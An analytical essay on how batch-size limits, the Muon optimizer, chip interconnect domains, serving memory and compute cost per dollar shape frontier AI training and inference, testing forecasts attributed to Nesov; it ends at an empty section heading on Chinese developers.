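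This doesn't necessarily mean Muon has a larger critical batch size, which would require its relative advantage over AdamW to grow with the batch. If Muon needed a fifth less data at every batch size, it would also need a fifth fewer steps, and B_crit, the ratio of minimum data to minimum steps, would stay the same. Essential AI saw the advantage grow with the batch when the target loss was fairly high, but at lower losses it could say only that the advantage did not shrink. The evidence is therefore weakest at low losses, which matter most because well-trained models reach them.

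In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) at Nvidia trained a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, three billion of them active, on three trillion tokens. Zhang's fit gives a batch-size limit of about 17 million tokens for that much data. Nvidia's usual batch was 25 million tokens, and with Muon they also tried 50 and 75 million. Tripling the batch to 75 million lowered the model's average score from 62.2 to 61.9 percent in coding and from 82.5 to 81.5 percent in mathematics, while its score on one harder test of general knowledge fell from 58.2 to 55.6. In other experiments, Muon and a related optimizer, SOAP, remained stable with batches of up to 100 million tokens, where AdamW did worse.

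Part of this tolerance may come from the architecture. The 30-billion-parameter model sends each token to 6 of its 128 experts, so an expert processes, on average, less than 5 percent of the batch. Only the parts that every token passes through process the whole batch. A dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, might not tolerate such large batches.

Khona and colleagues also trained a model with 72 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. Its loss was lower with Muon and a batch of 50 million tokens than with AdamW and a batch of 25 million. Because both the optimizer and the batch size changed, this shows that the combination works but not how much larger Muon's limit is. Benchmark results were mixed, with coding scores rising from 59.0 to 63.5 percent and mathematics scores falling from 84.0 to 80.8.

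None of these studies measured how Muon's critical batch size grows with data. Sato, Naganuma and Iiduka (2025), in *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer*, derived a lower bound for it, but the bound contains quantities that developers cannot observe directly, so it gives no number of tokens. They also define the critical size differently, as the batch that minimises the total number of gradient calculations. Muon also requires careful tuning at large batches. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) tested more than 200 rules for transferring Muon's settings from a small batch to a larger one, and no rule worked well for both a language model and an image model.

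A better optimizer or a gradual increase in batch size lets a developer add chips now, but Nesov's claim depends on how fast the critical batch size grows with compute. If Muon doubled the critical size at every scale, a developer could use twice as many copies of its model, but the next hundredfold increase in compute would still raise the limit only about threefold.

### Whether the growth is fast enough

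If a developer uses a hundred times as much compute and follows the usual advice to increase parameters and data equally, each grows tenfold. The critical batch size rises 2.95-fold, so the run can use about three times as many copies of the model. Finishing in the same time requires a hundred times as many chips, so each copy must run on about 34 times as many as before (100/2.95), although the model is only ten times larger.

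For example, if the smaller run used 800 chips, with 100 copies of the model on 8 chips each, the larger run would use about 80,000 chips, with about 295 copies on 271 chips each. Each chip would hold less than a third as many parameters as before. The larger run would also take 3.4 times as many steps, because the data grow tenfold and the batch only about threefold. To finish in the same total time, it would have to complete each step in less than a third of the time.

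The table shows the same calculation for a tenfold increase and for the division of compute that Kaplan and colleagues recommended in 2020. Every figure is a multiple of the smaller run's value, and the length of the run stays the same.

| | 10× compute | 100× compute | 100× compute, divided as in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 3.2 | 10 | 29 |
| Data | 3.2 | 10 | 3.5 |
| Batch size and copies | 1.7 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
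| Steps | 1.8 | 3.4 | 1.15 |
| Chips per copy | 5.8 | 34 | 33 |
| Chips per parameter | 1.8 | 3.4 | 1.15 |

Research since the 2020 rules has found that data should grow about as fast as parameters. Bergsma and colleagues summarise this research, and their own fit reproduced the rule. The critical batch size then has to grow as fast as the data to prevent the number of steps from rising. That would require an exponent of 1, but the measured exponents are close to 0.5. Even with an exponent of 0.6, each copy would need 25 times as many chips. Nesov's claim would be almost exactly right under the 2020 rules, because most of the extra compute would go into a larger model, which occupies more chips, and the number of steps would hardly change.

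#### Avoiding the finer division

A developer whose network cannot support so many chips per copy can instead let the run take longer. If chips per copy grow only tenfold, like the model, the run uses about 30 times as many chips and takes 3.4 times as long. A three-month run would then last ten months, slightly more than the nine months Epoch AI expects to be the economic limit. If chips per copy cannot grow at all, the run takes 34 times as long, or eight and a half years.

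The developer can also use a larger batch and train on more data than a smaller batch would need. Suppose the original run used a fifth of its critical batch size. By McCandlish's formula, the larger run could keep the original number of steps with a batch 1.3 times its own critical size. That would take 1.9 times as much data as planned, and therefore nearly 200 times the original number of chips instead of 100 times. The extra chips would be expensive, but a rich developer might be willing to pay for them.

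The extra compute needed rises steeply for a developer that already uses large batches. If the original run used more than about 42 percent of its critical batch size, no batch would be large enough, because the larger run would need more steps even with perfect gradients. By Zhang's fit, Nvidia's usual batch of 25 million tokens was already at around 30 percent, so adding copies can soon stop working, however many chips the developer buys.

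Developers can also train a smaller model on more data. Bergsma and colleagues found that this can be the fastest way to reach a given loss when developers can only add copies of the model, because each step is shorter and the critical batch size is larger. If chips could instead share all the arithmetic for each token without delay, training a larger model on less data would be faster. The network connecting a developer's chips therefore affects which model the developer should train, as well as how quickly.

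#### What depends on the network

The measurements support a limited version of Nesov's claim. The critical batch size rises with scale, and recent work on Muon suggests that developers have more room to increase it than older experiments implied. But when a run grows a hundredfold, batch growth accounts for only a factor of 3. For a tenfold lead, it accounts for a factor of 1.7, so each copy of the model must spread over 5.8 times as many chips. Whether a developer with ordinary chips can turn a lead in chip count into a proportionally larger run depends mostly on how well those chips work together.

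Muon makes this harder in one respect, because it needs a layer's whole matrix to calculate an update, whereas AdamW can update each parameter separately wherever it is stored. Khona and colleagues warn that the benefit of large batches depends on handling the matrices without long waits for communication, and they had to write new software that assigns complete layers to chips.

In the example with 271 chips per copy, tensor parallelism across all of them would require the chips to exchange data in every layer, in a group far larger than the usual eight H100s. An engineer could instead divide each layer among eight chips and connect 34 such groups in a pipeline. But a 34-stage pipeline needs at least 34 portions of text in progress to keep every stage busy, and each copy's share of the batch is no larger than when the copy ran on eight chips.

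## What better chips change in training and in serving

Nesov thinks better chips mainly make training cheaper but matter much more for inference. Both parts of that claim depend on the scale-up domain, a group of chips whose network is fast enough for them to work together on one layer of a model. In Nvidia's H100 servers, a domain has eight chips. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) gives an example of a cluster in which each chip can exchange 600 gigabytes a second within its group of eight, but only 50 with chips outside it.

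### The smallest possible batch

Tensor parallelism makes chips exchange data in every layer, so developers mostly keep it within one domain. Each domain then works on its own piece of text. If that piece is at least one sequence, the stretch of text a model reads at once, then

smallest batch = (chips / chips per domain) × tokens per sequence

A pipeline doesn't lower this number, because every domain still needs a sequence to work on. With P stages and m portions of text per copy of the model, a simple pipeline leaves its chips idle for this share of the time:

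(P − 1) / (P − 1 + m)

With 16 stages and 16 portions, the idle share is 48 percent. Engineers can reduce it by giving each stage several separate blocks of layers, so that every portion passes through the stage several times. With eight blocks per stage, the idle share drops to about 10 percent, but traffic between stages increases. Another schedule removes the idle time by postponing part of the backward pass, but it needs at least 2P − 1 portions for P stages, or 31 for 16 stages.

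Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 16,384 H100 GPUs. The GPUs formed 2,048 domains, and for most of the run each batch contained 2,048 sequences of 8,192 tokens, or about 17 million tokens, which is the smallest batch the formula allows.

Nesov argued in December 2024 that even this batch was probably too large. Meta could easily have used a larger one if that had been better, but groups of eight chips prevented it from using a smaller one. This example led him to suspect that H100s were holding some developers back. Google's and Amazon's chips come in larger groups, which would give an advantage to Google and later to Anthropic. The table applies the formula to the systems he discussed, with sequences of 8,192 tokens.

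| Training system | Chips per domain | Domains | Smallest batch (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 Nvidia H100s | 8 | 2,048 | 17 million |
| 100,000 Nvidia H100s | 8 | 12,500 | 102 million |
| 400,000 Amazon Trainium 2 | 16 | 25,000 | 205 million |
| 400,000 Amazon Trainium 2 Ultra | 64 | 6,250 | 51 million |
| 100,000 Nvidia GB200s | 72 | 1,389 | 11 million |
| 100,000 Google TPUv6e | 256 | 391 | 3 million |

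Amazon's Trainium 2 chips help less than their 64-chip domains suggest. The 400,000 chips provide about as much compute as 250,000 H100s, but because there are so many, tensor parallelism must span 32 chips just to match the smallest batch of 100,000 H100s. Nesov accepted this point in the discussion of his post and added that spanning all 64 chips wasn't certain to work well.

Dividing a layer among more chips can also slow training, because each chip then multiplies smaller matrices. Patel and Nishball (2025) report in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* that GPT-3 trains better when four H100s share each layer than when all eight in the domain do. Its layers are 12,288 values wide, so each chip gets 3,072 values when four chips share a layer and 1,536 when eight do. Larger models have wider layers and can use larger domains, but a developer with 256 chips per domain might not want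 to divide every layer 256 ways.

The formula isn't a strict limit either, since developers can split a sequence among domains. Meta did this for sequences of 131,072 tokens, spreading each over 16 servers, and its chips' speed fell from 41 to 38 percent of their peak. But each server still held 8,192 tokens, so the case doesn't show how well smaller pieces would run.

### Whether small domains held training back

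In February 2025, two months after making that argument, Nesov claimed that ordinary chips are enough for larger runs. The two positions are hard to reconcile, and the available measurements support the later one.

Zhang and colleagues fitted this curve to models whose data grew in proportion to their parameters:

B = 93.2 × N^0.47

Here N is in millions of parameters and B is in sequences of 512 tokens. Llama 3 405B trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which would suit a model with about 740 billion parameters at the paper's ratio of data to parameters. For that size, the curve gives a batch of about 53,000 sequences, or 27 million tokens. The version used earlier for DeepSeek V3, which starts from the amount of data, gives about 36 million tokens. Llama 3's batch was smaller than both estimates.

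Neither estimate deserves much confidence, because both extrapolate as far beyond the measured amounts of data as the V3 estimate did. Llama 3 also had over 300 times as many parameters as the largest model tested. If the plateau of about 17 million tokens that Merrill and colleagues found applies to larger models, Meta was already at the limit.

Meta used smaller batches for the first 2.9 trillion tokens of training, then the full batch of 17 million tokens for about 11 trillion more. It may have planned this because it expected the critical batch size to rise during training. It may also have increased the batch size because it added chips partway through, in which case the schedule is little evidence of which size it preferred.

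The formula's minimum batch of 102 million tokens is more of a problem for a cluster of 100,000 H100s. Nesov estimates that such a cluster can train a model with 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in four months. At 20 tokens per parameter, the run would use about 37 trillion tokens. For that much data, Zhang's two curves give critical batch sizes of about 42 and 54 million tokens, roughly a fifth of the critical size as McCandlish and colleagues define it. Their formula therefore implies that the run would need 38 to 50 percent more data than with very small batches. That is expensive, but it would not stop a developer with enough money. Nesov himself says that OpenAI and xAI trained GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 on systems of about this size in 2024.

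Measured speeds also suggest that ordinary chips work well together at the scales developers have reported. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained at 43 percent of peak speed on 8,000 H100s and 41 percent on 16,000 with the same batch size, so doubling the number of chips made training about 1.9 times as fast. Patel and Nishball found no clear decline in efficiency for the same model between 576 and 2,304 H100s, but they increased the batch size along with the number of chips, which is easier than keeping it fixed.

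As of August 2025, according to Patel and Nishball, nobody had completed a large training run on Nvidia's newer GB200 racks, which join 72 chips in one domain. The software was immature and the copper connections inside the racks kept failing. Developers were still training frontier models on H100s, H200s and Google's TPUs. A GB200 also cost about 1.6 times as much to own and run as an H100, so it had to train more than 1.6 times as fast to save money. Better software sped up H100s by nearly that much during 2024, raising a GPT-3 benchmark on 128 of them from 34 to 54 percent of peak speed.

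### When moving data limits a training run

Small domains become a bigger obstacle as runs grow. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated how large a three-month run could get before chips spent too much time waiting for data. An experiment would have needed millions of chips, so they simulated the runs with a program that searches for the fastest way to divide a model among a given number of chips.

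A chip sits idle waiting for data when its share of a matrix multiplication is too small. With 8-bit numbers, an H100 can do about 299 multiply-adds in the time it takes to move one byte to or from its memory. Keeping it busy takes matrices of roughly 900 by 900 values. Adding chips cuts the matrices into smaller pieces unless the model gets wider or the batch gets larger. Smaller pieces can also leave chips waiting for data from each other over the network, because each chip has less arithmetic to do between exchanges.

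The table gives the size of run at which chips fall below 80 percent of the speed a single chip can sustain. Sparse models here are mixture-of-experts models.

| Hardware | Dense model (FLOP) | Sparse model (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 3 × 10²⁷ | 2 × 10²⁷ |
| A100 | 3 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| H100 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| H100, delays cut to a tenth | 1 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| H100, all chips in one fast network | 4 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁹ |
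| H100, both improvements | 5 × 10³¹ | 1 × 10³² |

The H100 has a slightly lower limit on training run size than the older A100. A group of eight H100s does about 3.2 times as much arithmetic as eight A100s, but its connection to other groups is only twice as fast. A faster chip can therefore be worse for very large runs if its network speed doesn't increase as much as its computing speed.

Beyond these limits, more chips still help, but less than proportionally. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect each chip's useful output to fall in inverse proportion to roughly the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. Ten times as many chips would do only 4.6 to 5.6 times as much work, so a developer's tenfold lead in chips would give it a roughly fivefold lead in the size of its training run.

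#### The latency limit

Latency, the unavoidable delay in starting a calculation or sending a message, sets a harder limit that more chips cannot overcome. In the simplified model behind the estimate, each layer needs two matrix multiplications in the forward pass, and the backward pass must wait for at least two more. If a model has L layers and each multiplication takes at least t seconds, one training step takes at least 4Lt seconds. A model with N parameters trained on 20 tokens per parameter needs 20N/B steps with a batch of B tokens, so

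shortest training time = 80 × N × L × t / B

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed 100 layers, a batch of four million tokens and a delay of nine microseconds. They had measured about half of that delay on an A100 and added the rest as an allowance for the network. Under these assumptions, each step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, so about 2.2 billion steps fit into three months. That is enough to train a model with about 440 trillion parameters, which takes about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Latency starts to waste chips' time in smaller training runs, at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, because keeping a pipeline full requires more portions of text than getting a single portion through as fast as possible.

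Llama 3's training steps took about six seconds each, so latency was far from limiting Meta. Developers scaling up further would probably run out of money before latency limited them. At September 2024 rental prices, a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars.

#### Ways around the limits

Both limits are very sensitive to batch size. In the simplified formulas, the largest possible run grows with the square of the batch size divided by the number of layers. Llama 3's batch was already about four times the assumed four million tokens. Using Llama 3's batch size and changing nothing else raises both limits about 18-fold.

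How batch size grows with scale matters even more. The simulation assumes that a hundredfold increase in compute allows a batch 2.2 times larger, whereas Zhang's measurements suggest about three times. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also tried a steeper relation published by DeepSeek, under which the batch would grow 4.6-fold, and this raised the limit for H100s from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP. They considered this optimistic, partly because DeepSeek had trained many of its models on more data than is optimal for their size.

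Developers could also build models with fewer but wider layers, since several chips can work on a wide layer at once but must process successive layers in order. Zhang and colleagues enlarged one model by widening its layers and another by adding layers, and found similar critical batch sizes, so choosing width would not obviously reduce the usable batch size. However, there is little research on how much quality a very wide, shallow model would lose.

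#### How near the runs of 2026 come

In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026), Nesov estimates that the largest pretraining runs behind 2026 models used about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, assuming 200,000 H100s or 300,000 Trainium 2 Ultra chips running for three months at 40 percent of peak speed. This estimate is about a fifteenth of the compute at which H100s would start to lose efficiency, and less than a ten-thousandth of the latency limit. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is a fortieth of the first limit.

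These margins support Nesov's view of training, at least for now. But he expects runs of 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP for 2027 models and 2 × 10²⁸ for 2028 models, which would reach the estimated limit for H100s. By then the leaders should have enough 72-chip racks. A developer that still had only groups of eight chips would get less from each one, and it might lose more than in the simulation, because Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed chips never fail.

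### Why serving a large model takes a large domain

During inference, a model generates one token at a time. For each token, the chips must read from memory both the model's parameters and its KV cache, which is its record of the text so far. Reading takes longer than the arithmetic, so developers process many requests together, which lets the chips read the parameters once for all of them. Each request still needs its own KV cache, so a large model needs chips with enough memory to hold its parameters and many KV caches, and the chips must be able to read both quickly.

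Processing a prompt is less demanding than generating a response because the model can process all the prompt's tokens at once, as in training. Ordinary chips do this well, and prompts account for most of the text that models handle. Nesov notes that input made up 98 percent of the tokens that Claude Sonnet 4.5 processed through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. The memory limit therefore applies to a small share of tokens, the output that users wait for.

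Nesov turns the limit into a maximum model size. Suppose a model's parameters fill half the memory of k domains, which form a pipeline, and KV caches fill the other half. If a chip takes T milliseconds to read its whole memory, producing the next piece of text takes

(k + 1) × T / 2

milliseconds. Each domain needs T/2 to read its parameters, which adds up to kT/2. The domains also read the KV caches of the requests they are currently working on, which takes another T/2 in total. Nesov requires 80 tokens a second and assumes that speculative decoding, in which the system guesses several tokens ahead and keeps those the model would have chosen, yields three tokens per pass. That leaves 37.5 milliseconds for a pass. His maximum sizes assume that each parameter takes up 4 bits.

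| Nvidia system | Chips per domain | Memory per domain | Time to read it | Domains in pipeline | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 8 | 0.64 TB | 20 ms | 2 | 1.3 trillion parameters |
| H200 server | 8 | 1.1 TB | 30 ms | 1 | 1.1 trillion |
| GB200 rack | 72 | 14 TB | 24 ms | 2 | 27 trillion |
| GB300 rack | 72 | 20 TB | 36 ms | 1 | 20 trillion |
| Rubin rack | 72 | about 20 TB | 13 ms | 4 | 83 trillion |

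Moving from an H100 server to a GB200 rack raises the maximum model size about twentyfold, far more than the increase in arithmetic speed per chip. More memory alone doesn't help, because it takes longer to read. The H200 and GB300 have more memory than the H100 and GB200 but support slightly smaller models at this speed.

These sizes are too high for real systems because the calculation leaves out network delays. They are also limits only at one chosen speed. Nesov thinks GPT-4.5 may have had about seven trillion parameters. In that case, OpenAI would have needed five servers, each with eight B200 chips, to run one copy, and that copy could have generated at most 44 tokens a second for each user.

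By this estimate, 2024 was the hardest year for developers, because they had enough compute to train models with about four trillion parameters, but their servers could run models with only a little over one trillion at a reasonable speed. The richest developers could therefore make only limited use of some of their compute advantage, since the models it could have produced would have been too slow or expensive to sell.

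### Nvidia's racks against Google's and Amazon's chips

Nvidia's competitors had larger domains earlier. Nesov gives 6 TB of memory for Amazon's Trainium 2 Ultra, 8 TB for Google's TPUv6e and 50 TB for the smallest 256-chip group of Google's TPUv7 (Ironwood). Nvidia's older eight-chip servers have 0.6 to 1.4 TB.

In late 2025 he concluded that Google and Anthropic could serve larger models than OpenAI. He believed that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 had several trillion parameters, and that OpenAI would have to keep the smaller GPT-5 as its main model until it had enough GB200 and GB300 racks, which he expected in mid to late 2026. OpenAI could release a bigger model sooner, but only with high prices or tight usage limits.

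OpenAI's recovery would then be brief. Google and Anthropic were due to get Ironwood chips on the scale of a gigawatt during 2026, which Nesov thought would let them serve models with tens of trillions of parameters around the end of the year. Nvidia would respond with Rubin Ultra chips in a much larger domain, on sale in 2027, but OpenAI wouldn't have enough of them until late 2028 or 2029. Until then, it would be limited to smaller flagship models unless it got TPUs or something similar.

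#### DeepSeek's 320 chips

A reader objected that DeepSeek had found a way to use many small domains together, and that other companies' engineers could presumably do the same. The reader said DeepSeek serves V3 on units of at least 320 chips, spread over 40 servers. If these are H800s, 320 of them have 25.6 TB of memory, more than a GB300 rack.

DeepSeek does this with expert parallelism, which places a mixture-of-experts model's experts on different chips and sends each token to the ones selected for it. V3 selects eight of 256 experts for each token in each layer. When the experts are spread across many servers, tokens have to cross the slow network in every layer. DeepSeek reduced this traffic during pretraining by sending each token to at most four servers.

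In another discussion, Nesov says that this works but is much less efficient than keeping a model within one large domain. The amount of data sent between servers also grows with the number of active parameters. V3 has only 37 billion, so its traffic is light. A model with 30 times as many would load the same network much more heavily.

The objection refutes any claim that a model must fit in one domain, and Nesov agrees that he is describing costs, not hard limits. In his illustration, doubling a model's size takes it out of the efficient range and triples the cost of serving it, for a modest gain in quality. A developer short of chips would avoid that. But nobody outside the companies knows how steeply costs rise for their actual models, and that depends on engineering that DeepSeek improved considerably.

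### Why reinforcement learning has the same limit

Reinforcement learning includes a lot of inference, so the memory limit applies to it too. Nesov estimated in 2025 that reasoning models would need to generate about 50,000 tokens per attempt while keeping about 100,000 tokens in the KV cache. Nesov thinks the lack of such long answers before 2025 may be why Nvidia never shipped a planned 256-chip domain for its Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

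At 80 tokens a second, a 50,000-token attempt takes more than ten minutes. If each update waits for a new set of attempts, about 12,600 updates fit into three months. At the 44 tokens a second Nesov estimates for GPT-4.5, only about 7,000 would fit. Buying more eight-chip servers lets the model make more attempts at once, but each attempt still takes as long. The developer gets larger batches but no more updates, and larger batches help only up to the critical batch size.

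Developers can relieve this by starting new attempts before earlier ones finish, though some attempts then come from a slightly outdated version of the model. They also need fewer large domains for reinforcement learning than for serving every customer. Nesov suggests that a company can train a larger model on the first racks of a new generation, then sell it widely once the rest arrive. A shortage of good chips should therefore delay the wide release of a large reasoning model more than it delays training.

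### What happened to the forecast about OpenAI

By mid-2026 Nesov thought that Nvidia's racks could hold the largest models if they were only moderately sparse. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, he calculates that the best model for a training run of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP has about 10 trillion parameters, of which 1.3 trillion are active. At 4 bits per parameter, it would take up 5 TB and fit in a single GB200 rack. A much sparser model, with more total parameters for each active one, could still be too large. Nesov expects pretraining compute to become the main limit only in 2028, when the next generation of racks arrives.

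He thinks Anthropic's Mythos 5 probably used that much pretraining compute, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 possibly did too. If GPT-5.5 fell short, its base model could have reached that amount with more training for GPT-5.6. On these estimates, the first part of the forecast was about right, since OpenAI caught up in size during 2026 as Nvidia's racks arrived. The forecast also said OpenAI would soon fall behind again, this time to models with tens of trillions of parameters. That looks wrong for 2026, because the forecast for those models had moved to 2027. OpenAI announced the release of GPT-6 Astra in September. A reader of Nesov's had earlier repeated a rumour that GPT-6 would have 10 trillion parameters, which Nvidia's racks could handle.

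All of this depends on guesses about model sizes. Nesov estimated that GPT-5 has 300 to 900 billion parameters, and one critic estimated about two trillion. The critic pointed out that by the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft, which supplied much of OpenAI's compute, had more capacity in Nvidia's Blackwell chips than in older ones. The critic also noted that eight B200s can hold two trillion parameters at 4 bits per parameter. If the critic is right, small domains never restricted OpenAI as much as Nesov believed. Nesov replied that when chips are scarce, a company's main model has to run on all of them, including the old ones.

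xAI's releases are another reason for caution. Nesov thought that the company, with fewer users to serve, might be able to offer a six-trillion-parameter Grok 5 from early 2026. Yet Elon Musk put the size of Grok 4.20, a model from that year, at 500 billion parameters. Having enough memory for a large model doesn't mean that a developer will have one ready to sell.

Memory could remain the limit in 2028. Nesov expects that year's largest models to have 240 trillion parameters, nearly three times what his calculation allows for Rubin racks of the current design. They would need Kyber, the larger rack Nvidia plans for Rubin Ultra. The reader who repeated the GPT-6 rumour also cited a report that Kyber would arrive late. OpenAI could respond by building a less sparse model, with fewer total parameters for each active one. By Nesov's figures, a model with eight total parameters per active one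 would fit in the Rubin racks but have about half the effective compute of a model with thirty. The loss would probably be smaller in practice, since sparse models need more training data and Nesov expects developers to be short of it by then.

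## Whether more chips or cheaper chips drive progress

Nesov argues that developers can make up for worse chips by spending more. If he is right, spending should account for much of the growth in training compute. His own two-year figures are consistent with this, with a sixfold rise in the cost of a frontier training system and a 2.2-fold rise in compute per dollar.

### Splitting the growth

Nesov's two factors multiply, and 6 × 2.2 comes to about 13, which matches his total of 14 apart from rounding. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each factor gets a share:

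share of one factor = ln(factor) / sum of ln(all factors)

The natural logarithm of 6 is 1.79 and that of 2.2 is 0.79, so spending accounts for 69 percent of the growth and cheaper compute for 31 percent.

Epoch AI split the growth differently, using 63 models released since 2018 that were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. The number of chips per run grew 1.69-fold a year, training time 1.53-fold and performance per chip 1.41-fold. Total training compute grew 4.17-fold a year, but the three factors multiply to only 3.65 because Epoch lacks some of the figures for many models. For models with all three, the product grew 4.27-fold a year. The number of chips accounted for about 40 percent of the growth, and for 48 percent among the five largest models.

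Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected data on about 500 of the clusters that developers train on and fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they opened. Performance grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and early 2025, with more chips and faster chips contributing equally. Hardware cost grew 1.9-fold a year.

| What grew | Factors | Shares | Source |
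|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training system, over two years | Spending 6, compute per dollar 2.2 | 69%, 31% | Nesov |
| Largest training runs, per year | Chips 1.69, training time 1.53, performance per chip 1.41 | 41%, 33%, 27% | Epoch AI |
| Largest training runs, per year | Spending 3.5, compute per dollar 1.4 | 78%, 22% | Epoch AI |
| Leading clusters, per year | Chips 1.6, performance per chip 1.6 | 50%, 50% | Pilz and colleagues |
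| Leading clusters, per year | Spending 1.9, compute per dollar 1.3 | 70%, 30% | Pilz and colleagues |
| All AI chips sold, per year | Spending 1.7, compute per dollar 1.49 | 56%, 44% | Epoch AI |

The shares are calculated from the factors. In the third, fifth and sixth rows, one of the two factors is also calculated, by dividing the total growth by the other factor.

Cheaper compute contributes more to the industry as a whole than to the largest systems, because the leading developers have increased their spending faster than everyone else. These shares also don't show what caused the growth. Pilz and colleagues describe a cycle in which investment paid for better clusters, which produced more capable models, which attracted more investment. If chips had not improved, developers would probably have spent less as well.

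### Faster chips and cheaper compute

The table has two rows for Pilz and colleagues' clusters. Better hardware contributes half of the growth in the row based on chip counts but under a third in the row based on dollars, because faster chips also cost more. Cost grew 1.9-fold a year and the number of chips grew 1.6-fold, so hardware cost per chip rose about 19 percent a year. That extra expense counts as technical progress in the chip-based row and as spending in the dollar-based row.

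Over a longer period, performance per chip has grown much faster than performance per dollar. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 delivers roughly 200 times the performance of the P100, a chip from 2016, but costs 5.5 times as much after inflation, so performance per dollar has grown only about 37-fold.

The definition of one chip also changes. In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), Nesov notes that each of Nvidia's Blackwell chips contains two dies, or pieces of silicon, and does about 2.5 times as much arithmetic as an H100, so the gain per die is only 1.25-fold. Someone who counted dies instead of chips would attribute more of the growth to quantity and less to quality, though the total cost would be the same.

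Performance per dollar is therefore the better measure for a developer with a fixed budget. Epoch found that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49 percent more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90 percent range of 36 to 66 percent. Performance per dollar grew only about 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips. A growth rate measured over one or two years thus depends heavily on where that period falls between chip generations.

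### What cheaper chips do to a compute gap

Over time, cheaper compute lets every developer train larger models. Its effect on the gap between two developers depends on who can buy it. If B is a developer's budget and P the compute it gets per dollar, the gap between developers 1 and 2 is

C₁ / C₂ = (B₁ / B₂) × (P₁ / P₂)

Suppose a leader spends $50 billion and a follower spends $5 billion, and both rent the same chips at the same price, so the leader has ten times the compute. If a new generation of chips doubles compute per dollar for both, each can train models with twice the compute, and the gap is still tenfold. If only the follower gets the new chips, the gap shrinks to fivefold, and if only the leader gets them, it widens to twentyfold.

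Cheaper chips alone rarely make up for a large difference in budgets. If compute per dollar grows 49 percent a year, it takes 2.8 years to triple and 5.8 years to grow tenfold. A follower with a tenth of the leader's budget would therefore need chips nearly six years ahead of the leader's to have equal compute.

However, Epoch's estimates for late 2025 show large differences between individual chips, measured relative to an H100 at its 2025 price.

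| Chip | Designer | Performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | Nvidia, reduced version for China | 0.32 |
| H100 | Nvidia | 1.00 |
| GB200 | Nvidia | 1.76 |
| GB300 | Nvidia | 2.33 |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 4.38 |
| TPU v6e | Google | 5.88 |

The table is biased toward Google and Amazon because Epoch used the prices they pay their manufacturing partners, which do not include a markup like the one Nvidia charges its customers. The figures also cover only the chip and are based on its theoretical peak speed.

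A chip is only part of the cost of a training system. Nesov puts a system of 100,000 H100s at about $45,000 per chip, including the network, building and power supply. Epoch puts the 2024 price of the H100 itself at $28,000, which leaves $17,000 for everything else. TPU v6e chips with the same peak performance as one H100 cost about $4,400. If everything else cost the same, a TPU system would cost $21,400 for the equivalent of each H100, and Google's sixfold advantage in chip cost would shrink to about twofold for the whole system.

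#### Google

Estimates of the full cost of Google's newer chip, the TPUv7, suggest an advantage of about the same size. The Decoder reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis puts Google's total cost of ownership per chip 44 percent below that of a comparable Nvidia GB200 system. The two chips are nearly equal in peak speed, so Google gets nearly 1.8 times as much compute per dollar. Google trained Gemini 3, a frontier model, entirely on TPUs.

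SemiAnalysis's *Internal vs external TCO* puts Google's cost at about $1.03 per TPUv7-hour. At Epoch's conversion rate of 2.3 H100s per TPUv7, this is about $0.45 per H100-equivalent hour, a third of the $1.34 that long contracts typically cost in 2025. Part of the difference is the profit of the companies renting out the chips. Google has not published its own costs, so the comparison depends on SemiAnalysis's model.

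If Google's AI laboratory gets 1.8 times as much compute per dollar as OpenAI, it could match OpenAI's compute with 56 percent of the budget. But this helps only if Google gives the laboratory the chips, and Google uses many of its chips for other purposes.

Google is also sharing the advantage. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, equal in compute to two million H100s. That is more compute than OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Some TPUs go to Anthropic, which SemiAnalysis says has committed to more than a million of them.

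#### Anthropic

Anthropic uses Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's chips. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *TPUv7*, reported that Claude Opus 4.5 relied mostly on Google's and Amazon's chips for both training and serving. SemiAnalysis estimates from its model that an outside customer such as Anthropic could pay 30 to 50 percent less for a unit of useful compute on TPUs than on Nvidia systems. That would give it 1.4 to 2 times as much compute per dollar.

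In 2025, OpenAI spent 2.4 times as much as Anthropic on cloud computing but had only 1.5 times as much capacity at the end of the year. Under the formula, this implies that Anthropic got about 1.6 times as much capacity per dollar. That is within SemiAnalysis's range, but it is a weak check because Anthropic may have added most of its chips late in the year.

Anthropic may have lost some of this advantage in 2026. Epoch AI thinks the company may be paying SpaceX a large premium for the Colossus data centres. Google pays SpaceX roughly $4.50 an hour, more than three times the typical price of a long contract in 2025. That difference is larger than the difference between Google's chips and Nvidia's, so the timing of a compute purchase can matter more than the choice of chip.

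#### Chinese developers under export controls

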